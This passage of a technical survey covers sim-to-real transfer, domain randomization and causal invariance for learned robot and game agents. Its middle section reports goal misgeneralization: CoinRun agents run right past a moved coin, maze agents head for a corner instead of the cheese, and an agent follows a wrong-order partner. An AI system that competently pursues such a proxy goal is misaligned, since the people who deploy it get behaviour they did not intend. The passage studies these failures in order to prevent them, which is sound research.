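Engineers can measure a robot's motors before it walks, but not every floor it will cross. To measure the joints, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints back and forth for 20 to 60 seconds. A search algorithm then tries thousands of simulated copies to find the settings that best reproduce the movement. These settings are the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints. They stay fixed while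 the walking policy trains, and the simulation varies the ground friction, the terrain and the pushes.

The legs touch nothing during the recording, so it can't be used to measure ground friction, which is left to randomization. For the joints, a randomization range centred on the wrong value could exclude the true one. In one hip joint, the fitted inertia was about four times the value expected from tests of a single motor, far outside a range of 20% either side of the expected value.

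The researchers used the method on three main four-legged robots and ten others. On ANYmal, it cut the energy needed to travel a given distance by 32% compared with their earlier controllers. They also changed the reward to penalise energy losses more accurately, so better measurement may account for only part of the saving.

Unlike Hwangbo's network, this method doesn't need torque sensors, and its few parameters each have a physical meaning. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), a simpler actuator model predicted torque more accurately than three kinds of neural network on all five real walking runs.

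*Physical AI* describes combining the two approaches by measuring the most important parameters first and then randomizing the remaining uncertainty. Rizvi and Tomar recommend the same order based on their simulated pendulum, where measurement took about five test runs with low sensor noise and closer to fifty with high noise.

Measurements also go out of date. Tan and colleagues varied Minitaur's motor strength and battery voltage because motors wear and batteries run down. Over more than three months, ANYmal gained about 2 kg in some configurations and received a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff. The policies trained on its original motors, with modest variation in its body, kept working without retraining.

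## Agents that learned the wrong goal in varied games and mazes

The robots in the earlier cases usually failed by dropping the block, missing the target or falling over. A trained system can also fail by skilfully doing the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this failure in simple video games. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal. Games suit the experiment because a program can generate endless varied levels while the researchers control what stays the same.

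### A coin that never moved

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. Touching an obstacle is fatal. A program builds each level from a random number. Agents with a small network scored much better on familiar levels than on new ones when they had trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some of the gap remained at 16,000. The best agents played a new level at every attempt, about two million in all.

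The levels also vary in appearance. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) count 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. They added more variation by passing the agent's images through a small network with random, constantly changing weights, which distorted colours and textures. In unfamiliar scenery, their agents collected the coin in 58.7% of levels, compared with 39.8% for an earlier method that covered parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Random textures had similarly helped Tobin's detector. But the coin was still always at the right-hand end, so an agent that only ran right could have earned the same score.

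Langosco and colleagues trained agents in this standard game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. To find out what attracted them there, the researchers made the end wall permeable. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

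The critic, which estimates the expected return during training, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on its estimates. So even two networks trained together on the same reward can learn different proxies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from mere incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's path τ is under two explanations. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward R, and the other is a mixture of policies that pursue nothing in particular:

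$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward R or policy d. If the agent earns little of the true reward but the goal-seeking explanation is more probable, the agent counts as pursuing a wrong goal. In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation. When the agent got stuck, its path fitted the other explanation slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

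An agent running right often hits the coin by accident, so counting collected coins is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a normally trained agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved and jumped to the right, regardless of what was on screen. The trained agent could have done better just by surviving more obstacles. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed. In a similar check, Langosco's agents missed the coin slightly less often than if they had ignored it, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

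### Moving the coin during training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further. Varying the layouts and scenery had not achieved this, because running right still led to the coin however a level looked. A *distinguishing environment* is one where pursuing the proxy goal, here running right, loses reward. Creating one in this game required moving the coin.

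Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The agents also learned to collect coins placed earlier in the level. This wasn't guaranteed, since an agent that always ran to the last 20% before looking for the coin would have done just as well in training.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Widening the range of cheese positions can prevent an agent from learning to go to the corner, but still let it learn to go to that part of the maze. Which goal it learns, among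 those that fit the training mazes, depends on the game, the network and the training algorithm.

Training may need to vary more than position. In another of Langosco's mazes, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half the keys.

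In one of Shah's games, the fixed feature was the length of an attempt. The agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training attempts lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In 200-step attempts, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step attempts experienced periods without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

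Goal misgeneralization has also appeared in a system trained with ADR, the method behind OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. Shah and colleagues tested MEDAL-ADR, an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that always followed the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner. When Shah's group gave it a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners.

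### Colour or shape

In all these examples the proxy was a place, an object or a partner, but it can also be one feature of the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. If the designer wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal, but it had no way to learn from training whether colour or shape mattered.

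In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The original training mazes had varied in layout, size, background and goal position, but the goal had always been a yellow line. The researchers also noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem.

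But many agents chose the line when a green one replaced the red one. The network receives an image as separate grids of red, green and blue values, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either. An agent that relies on the red grid finds a green line hard to see and goes to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that choose the line rely on the green grid, where both objects are visible.

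With black backgrounds and a choice between a red line and a green one, about half of the agents that had a preference favored each color. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. In a separate group of 512 agents, also differing only by seed, some made choices that no other agent made. Good training scores are therefore weak evidence of which feature an agent has learned to follow, and one agent's test results may be a poor guide to another's behavior.

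Agents do not always prefer colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to find objects of various colours and shapes, then tested them on pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Most agents were trained first on one object and then on another, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Varying the goal later in training may therefore not erase what an agent learned earlier.

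A designer who wants the agent to find lines of any colour can vary the line's colour during training, as Tobin's program did for its target objects.

### How much reward a wrong goal loses

The 2% result raises the question of how many distinguishing levels training needs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a threshold C.

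Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share afterwards. Real training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that training may stop at and that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. Its average true return in the new levels satisfies

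$$V(\pi,\text{new}) \;<\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\text{new}) - \beta C$$

The proof builds a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and the true goal and a wrong one call for different behavior in only 1% of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best return may not rule it out. The wrong policy can even have the higher average return. If the cheese is in the corner of a maze in 99% of levels, a policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that always goes for the cheese but gets lost 2% of the time averages 0.98.

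| Policy | Average return, cheese moved in 1% of levels | Average return, cheese always moved | Largest loss in any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes for the cheese, lost 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training on the average would favor the policy with the wrong goal. As both policies improve, it would favor the cheese-seeking policy only once that policy gets lost less than 1% of the time.

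The effect of distinguishing levels on the average return depends on both their share and the size of the loss in each. If pursuing the proxy lowers the return by 0.1 in each distinguishing level, even a 10% share lowers the average return by only 0.01. Under the theorem, training can stop at a policy with the wrong goal, but it won't necessarily do so. When no training level is distinguishing, even perfect optimization doesn't rule out the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies in every training environment, a capable agent that is optimal in training may still pursue the wrong one.

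### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short. Its *regret* in a level is the difference between the best achievable return and its own:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

Instead of maximising the average return, *minimax regret* looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

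$$\min_\pi \; \max_\theta \; G(\pi,\theta)$$

In the cheese example, the policy that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 when the cheese is somewhere else, no matter how rarely that happens in the original distribution.

The second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy could then act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average.

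Robots usually can't see everything about their surroundings. In the earlier example of the sliding block, the robot had to choose one speed without knowing whether the table was slippery or rough. The speed with the smallest maximum regret is about 1.62 m/s, which misses the target by 17 cm on both tables. If every real-world table were rough, a different speed would hit the target exactly, but minimax regret gives no reason to choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, in which the permitted shortfall grows from ε to ε + g. Here g is the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels minus the unavoidable regret in the mix the policy later encounters. For the rough tables, g is the square of the 17 cm miss, about 0.028 m².

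Choosing levels with low returns would be simpler, but it leads training towards impossible ones. When the researchers tried this in a maze, levels where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese eventually made up about 80% of the stored levels in most runs. No policy can earn any reward in these levels, so there is nothing to learn from them. Their regret is zero, so minimax regret training gives them no priority.

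### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three kinds of maze, each a 13-by-13 grid with random walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary domain randomization drew new levels from a fixed mix throughout training.

| Maze | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that ordinary randomization needed |
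|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels, they kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, still reaching the corner or dish or gathering surplus keys.

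The percentages depend on the experimental setup, so they are not general thresholds. In the dish maze, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the dish an easier cue to learn. With one copy of each, ordinary randomization worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels.

Training for longer also helped, as one would expect from the first theorem if more training brings the policy closer to the optimum. The standard run in the dish maze was 200 million steps. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained beyond that gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, ordinary randomization was still less reliable after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

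Regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and favour those with the highest estimated regret. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels that have already come up. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In most settings both increased the share of distinguishing levels, so agents learned the right goal with fewer of them in the original mix. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, where ordinary randomization failed, and some worked with a smaller share. Training took about twice as long as with ordinary randomization.

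Regret is difficult to measure, however, because the program has to know the best possible return. In practice, the researchers estimated this as the highest return that any attempt had achieved in that level. They also calculated it exactly by solving each maze. With the exact value, ACCEL worked in all three mazes even when only 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing. There is no comparable way to solve a robot hand's task exactly.

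With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomization in the keys-and-chests maze. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent with the wrong goal is unlikely to get a high return by chance. ACCEL then underestimates how much better the agent could have done on these levels and fails to select them.

All the regret-based methods in the main experiments also failed when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. The theorem applies only to levels that the program can reach, and ACCEL's changes could move walls but not separate the cheese from the corner. In another version, the designers let ACCEL put the cheese anywhere, and it worked even with no distinguishing levels at the start. They did not have to name the proxy goal in advance.

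Another option is to ask a person which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent images, but no rewards, from CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. Their program produced two possible goals that fitted the original training, and a person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. The method requires images from the new conditions. The result is also harder to reproduce because the program is proprietary, and the company that makes it employs some of the researchers.

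Training on distinguishing levels works only if the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but acknowledge that a designer's reward may be wrong in unusual situations. Choosing levels by regret could then reinforce the error. If the designer mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner in some rare mazes, an agent that went to the cheese would have high regret there, and training would repeat those mazes until the agent learned to go to the corner in them.

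### Rival goals in the robot-hand block task

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to turn a block to random target orientations. OpenAI did not design its trials to distinguish between the goals the hand could have learned, so this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

One possible proxy is to turn the block to a single favourite orientation. The random targets rule this out. If the program draws targets evenly from all orientations, the chance that one lies within an angle φ of the favourite is

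$$\frac{\varphi - \sin\varphi}{\pi}$$

The probability that a random target orientation falls within the success limit of 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, of any fixed orientation is 0.0034. A policy that always aimed for the same orientation would therefore match only about one target in 300, so nearly every training target distinguishes it from a policy that follows the target. In the maze, by contrast, the cheese may be moved in only 1% of levels.

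The goals of reaching the target and stopping there are harder to separate. In training, a new target appeared as soon as the block came within the limit, so the hand never had to hold it still, no matter how much friction and mass varied. Separating them would take a stricter rule for success, like the one in DeXtreme's harder test.

A subtler pair of goals is "the true orientation matches the target" and "the estimated orientation matches the target". The reward depended on the true orientation, but the policy received readings with simulated errors. For rotation about one axis, a reading y can be written as

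$$y_t = x_t + b + e_t$$

Here x is the true angle, b is an error that stays the same throughout an attempt, and e is an error that changes at every reading.

The changing error makes the goals differ slightly. A policy that tries to make the latest reading match the target will react to random noise. One with memory can get closer to the true angle by combining several readings and allowing for the block's movement between them. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error. But an error of a few degrees seldom matters when the limit is 23, so a policy that relies on the latest reading loses little reward. The first theorem shows why such a small loss may not rule that policy out.

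Averaging can't remove the constant error b, however. If b is zero on average and the policy has no other information about it, the best way to reach the true orientation is to act on the averaged reading. A policy pursuing the estimated orientation would do the same, so the two goals require the same finger movements even in attempts where b is large. Widening the range of b would lower the reward for both goals without making the movements differ. In Abdel Sadek's terms, most of this regret is unavoidable, because the policy can't observe which level it is in.

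The simulated policy also had information from the positions of the fingertips around a block, which can reveal a small tilt, and from the timing of target changes. The target changes only when the true angle is within 23 degrees of it, so if it changes while the reading is still 30 degrees away, the reading is wrong by at least 7 degrees. A policy with memory could use this to correct later readings, but OpenAI's tests don't show whether the policy learned to do so.

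On the real hand, that clue is reliable only if an independent measurement determines when the target changes. If the vision network's estimate is used instead, the target changes when the estimate is within 23 degrees of it, and a consistent error in the estimate goes unnoticed. The count of successes would be unreliable for the same reason. With an error of 5 degrees, the network's average, a counted success could be up to 28 degrees from the true target. That is a modest difference, but with an error of 30 degrees, the hand would miss the true target even when the estimate matched it exactly. Motion-capture markers could reveal such errors.

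The real robot could also have a consistent error that training never included. In simulation, the error b stays constant as the block turns, but a real vision network might be accurate for some orientations and wrong for others. A policy that had learned to correct for a constant error could then make the wrong correction.

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. A miss caused by a biased estimate may not qualify, because a hand whose only information about the block is wrong can't achieve the intended goal, whatever goal it learned. If the hand also has accurate information and ignores it, the case for a wrong goal is much stronger.

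Researchers could test this in simulation by giving the policy a second, accurate orientation sensor in addition to the camera estimate. If the two always agreed in training, the policy could learn to follow either one. Training attempts in which they disagreed would distinguish between these two goals, as long as the reward still used the true orientation and the policy could learn which sensor was accurate. After training, researchers could shift the camera estimate by 40 degrees and leave the other sensor unchanged. A policy pursuing the true orientation would still bring the block to the target, while one pursuing the camera estimate would turn it about 40 degrees too far or too little.

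## What the cases have in common: randomization as intervention

Tobin's program coloured each object without regard to its position, and Langosco's group moved the coin away from the end of the level. Both changes broke a link that would otherwise have held in every training world. Researchers who study cause and effect call such a change an *intervention*. Someone sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. Domain randomization is a large set of interventions, and what a network learns to ignore depends on which links those interventions break.

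### Breaking a link

Suppose every simulated scene has a red cone and a shorter blue cube at random places on a table. A network trained to point to the cone could pick the red object, the taller object or the cone-shaped one, and all three rules would be right in every scene.

The designer then has the program toss a coin for each object's colour. In half of the scenes exactly one object is red, and that object is the cone only half the time. In the other scenes the colours match, so a rule based on colour can only pick at random. Looking for red is now right 50% of the time. Looking for the taller object is still always right, because the heights have not changed.

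| Rule | Fixed simulator | Random colours | Random colours and heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the red object | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the taller object | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Choose the cone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a thousand more colours would not make the height rule any less reliable. Occasional randomization would make the colour rule only slightly less reliable. If the program tosses the coins in only a tenth of the scenes, looking for red is still right 95% of the time. The same problem arises when the cheese rarely leaves its corner.

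A network could also rely mainly on shape but let colour shift its answer slightly. The squared error that Tobin's detectors minimised penalises this. Say the detector estimates a position p as d(S) + h(C), where S is the shape information, C is the colour and the shift h(C) averages zero. If the program draws C independently of everything else, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-d(S)-h(C))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-d(S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[h(C)^2\big]$$

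so any shift due to colour simply adds error. "Everything else" matters here. If colour had nothing to do with the object's position but varied with the camera's tilt, the network could use it to correct for the tilt.

Real data often contain correlations that nobody intended. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with the horizontal pull. The trained policy then often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers removed the demonstrations that drove these failures.

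A policy can also come to depend on clutter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained two simulated arms to pass a cube from one to the other with six other cubes nearby. The policy performed much worse when those six were removed, even though the task looked easier without them. To address this, they intervened on the network instead of the scene. They switched image features on and off in random combinations during training, then kept the combination that worked best. This did about as well as domain randomization and needed no extra demonstrations.

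Interventions are much easier in a simulator than in a collection of photographs. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use the example of a network that tells cows from camels by looking for pasture or desert. To break that link properly, someone would have to take a cow to a desert. Randomly changing the colours in the photographs can stand in for this, on one condition:

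$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d, h_y)\big) = f\big(\text{do}(h_d),\, h_y\big)$$

Here h_d stands for features that depend on the place, such as the colour of the ground, h_y for features that depend on the animal, and f for the process that turns both into an image. Editing the finished image must give the same result as changing the place and then taking the photograph. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer usually can't check this. The edits may miss some features of the place or damage features of the animal. A simulator sets the features before it draws the image, so it avoids damaging the animal's features if the designer chooses the right features to vary. But it can't vary a feature it doesn't have.

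### Invariant causal prediction

The table of rules suggests a way to work backwards, from the relations that survive interventions to the variables that matter. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a statistical method. It needs data from several environments e, such as an undisturbed system and the same system after various interventions. It assumes that some set of variables S* predicts the outcome Y in the same way in all of them:

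$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The coefficients γ* are non-zero only for variables in S*. The error ε has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in S*. The set of direct causes of Y meets these conditions if the system is linear, nobody intervenes on Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

The method tests every set of variables, including the empty one. A set passes if its relation to Y appears to be the same in every environment. The method then reports only the variables common to all the sets that passed.

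A small example shows why the kind of variation matters. Let Y be how far a block slides. The candidate predictors are the strength of the push, X₁, and a sensor's reading of the distance, X₂:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta$$

The push X₁ causes the slide Y, and the slide causes the sensor reading. Suppose X₁ and ε each have variance 1, and the sensor noise η has variance 2. The best linear prediction of Y from the reading alone is then half the reading. With a better sensor whose noise has variance 0.5, the best linear prediction is 0.8 times the reading. The best prediction of Y from the push is X₁ with either sensor.

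| What differs between environments | Sets that pass | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four, including the empty set | Nothing |
| Sensor noise | Empty set; push | Nothing |
| Push strength | Push; push and reading | Push |
| Both | Push | Push |

Changing only the sensor isn't enough, because the distribution of distances stays the same and the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test. Changing only the push identifies the push as a cause, but it doesn't rule out a predictor that also uses the sensor reading. That predictor would fail if someone replaced the sensor.

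Peters and colleagues prove that, if each test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most α, the method reports a variable outside S* with probability at most α. This is because S* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, no variable outside S* can be in every set that passed. At least with unlimited data, new environments can only add to the variables that the data identify.

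Identifying all the causes takes stronger conditions. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, intervening separately on every variable other than Y is enough, provided each intervention moves the variable away from its usual average. So is having one undisturbed environment and one in which the noise in all those variables is randomly rescaled at once. The second setup resembles comparing a fixed simulator with a fully randomized one, although real robots are neither linear nor fully observed.

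The proviso about averages is necessary. In one of the paper's counterexamples, Y has two causes whose effects partly cancel. Holding either cause at its average leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the method identifies neither cause even though the experimenter has intervened on both.

When several explanations fit the data, invariant causal prediction keeps only what they share. A trained neural network agent has to act on one of them, as the CoinRun agents did by running right, and the designer gets no warning that other explanations fit the data too.

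*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) adapts the idea to learned features by seeking a representation on which the same final predictor is best in every training environment. Its theorem for linear systems requires more environments as the representation grows, although two were often enough in its experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that with limited environments, some predictors that still use features of the environment can meet the invariance condition and make fewer errors than the truly invariant one. An algorithm that selects for lower error would then choose the wrong predictor.

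Causes may also be the wrong thing to look for. An object's position causes the pixels in an image, so Tobin's detector, like a network that recognises camels, infers a cause from its effects. Ilse and colleagues argue that a method that searches for causes of the answer is therefore a poor fit for most image tasks. The detector needs a relation between shape and position that stays the same when the scenery changes, regardless of the direction of causation.

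### Choosing what to vary for a robot

In control, a state causes a reward, so the causal version fits better. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) study environments that look different but share underlying states, physics and reward. They also assume that every observation reveals the underlying state and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable.

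Under these assumptions, they prove that a policy can safely discard everything except the reward's direct and indirect causes. The direct causes alone aren't enough. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But future rewards also depend on how fast each is changing, so the policy needs that information too. A robot washing dishes needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but it can ignore the wallpaper.

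Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a task of swinging up a pole. They gave the policy extra inputs that copied the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. They also added slight noise to the true state, which made the policy more likely to rely on the clean copies. When tested with a multiplier of 3, their method lost much less performance than ordinary training on both environments together. In another experiment, on predicting how a simulated running robot moves, a version trained with one background colour did worse than one trained with two, since a model can't separate the background from the physics using a single environment.

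*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies this theory to domain randomization. It distinguishes interventions on the renderer, such as new table textures, from edits to the finished image, such as crops. If the reward is a linear function of the state variables with Gaussian noise, and training includes an intervention on each variable, then the data are enough to identify the reward's direct causes. Each variable has to change, but its new values don't have to be realistic, which fits Tobin's success with checkerboards and gradients.

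They also limit what to vary, arguing that an intervention is safe if it leaves the rewards and physics unchanged. If the task is to reach a red target, for example, recolouring the target means the image no longer matches the reward. This is useful advice, but their formal claim goes too far. They define a valid intervention as one that improves generalization, and claim that every intervention that leaves the task unchanged is valid. But an intervention that changes nothing also leaves the task unchanged, and it wouldn't improve generalization.

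Their method adds an explicit training objective for invariance, which teaches the network to represent images similarly if they lead to similar rewards, now and later. On a real Jaco arm that had to touch a target, the best policy trained this way succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 for one trained on the same kinds of variation without the added objective. Ten trials are too few to show which policy is better, but in simulation, over ten training runs per task, the objective generally helped in unfamiliar scenes.

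An engineer can partly check whether the chosen variation was enough. Leibovich and colleagues recorded how a trained policy's network responded to its own simulated images, then measured how unusual its responses to a set of real images were. If randomization has worked, the network should respond to both in similar ways. They multiplied this score by the policy's performance in held-out simulations to rank 60 grasping policies. The combined score predicted the real ranking better than either part alone. But it can only detect differences that are visible in the images, so it may miss that a table is slippery.

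### Content is whatever nobody varies

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a related result for networks that learn from images without labels. They describe an image as x = f(c, s), where the *content* c stays the same when someone alters the image and the *style* s may change. The network g sees pairs of images, x and x̃, that differ only in style. It learns to describe both in the same way while keeping its descriptions of different images as varied as possible:

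$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

H is the entropy, which measures how varied the descriptions are. Without it, the network could describe every image identically.

With unlimited data and perfect training, the description contains all the information about the content and nothing else. The proof requires that content and style be continuous, that each image correspond to exactly one combination of them, and that the description have as many dimensions as the content. Every style variable must also have some chance of changing, because one that never changes counts as content.

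So "content" here means whatever the alterations left unchanged, useful or not. In CoinRun, the coin's place at the end of the level would count as content. The researchers' experiments with rendered objects show how the choice of alteration determines which properties the network's description retains. They measured how well the description predicted each property, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

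| Alteration in training | Object's position | Object's colour | Object's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Large crops | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.97 |

Both kinds of alteration together work very well for recognising objects. Crops alone would work badly for Tobin's detector, because they remove the position it has to estimate.

In one of the experiments, which used artificial data, the description predicted style with a score of only 0.07 when style and content were unrelated, but 0.80 when content influenced style. The score rose because much of the style could then be guessed from the content, not because the network had failed to separate them. For the same reason, if dark tables tend to be rubbery, a policy's measurement of friction also contains some information about colour.

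### Why friction is different

These invariance results assume that the variation doesn't change the correct output. Varying friction violates this assumption. In the sliding-block example, each table requires a different speed, so a policy that internally represents both tables the same way can only use the compromise speed.

This is a practical danger in the method of Zhang and colleagues, which trains a classifier to predict the environment from the policy's internal description and penalises the description whenever the classifier can succeed. The penalty removes from the description whatever differs between the environments, whether that is wallpaper or friction. Mozifian and colleagues mention randomizing friction and mass, but their own condition that an intervention must not change the physics excludes both.

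Something does stay the same when friction varies, but it is a relation between variables. If a nudge at speed u moves the block a distance n, then a push at speed v moves it

$$\text{distance} = n\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^2$$

on any table with constant friction. The coefficient μ has cancelled out. Speed alone predicts different distances on different tables, but speed and nudge distance together predict the slide everywhere. The adaptive policy can therefore use one fixed rule, as long as it keeps the measurement that varies. The nudge doesn't cause the later slide, so this is a useful invariant relation without being a causal one. It works because the same friction acts on both movements.

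A single compromise policy can work across varied dynamics only in some tasks. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) considers an agent whose movements are rotated by an angle that differs between worlds, which is equivalent to keeping the movements normal and relocating the goal. If the angles in two worlds differ by 180 degrees, the right movements are opposite and averaging them cancels them out. In CartPole, by contrast, a policy that receives no information about the changed physics can still do well.

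When a compromise isn't good enough, the policy has to infer the physics from what just happened. *DADP* (2026) proposes isolating the information that lasts, with an encoder that summarises a stretch of experience that ended some time before the moment it has to predict. By then, passing details such as the robot's speed are out of date, but information about friction still holds. This too is a search for something invariant, but over time within one world instead of across worlds.

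Designers can also decide variable by variable. *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning* (2021) uses a simulator to find which object properties each setting of a robot's controller depends on, so that the policy receives only those. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) learns in simulation which variables affect which others, keeps that structure on the real robot, and adjusts only the probabilities to fit real data. For the block, this would mean using the simulator to learn that friction affects sliding, then measuring how much on the real table.

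### What a robust agent must have learned

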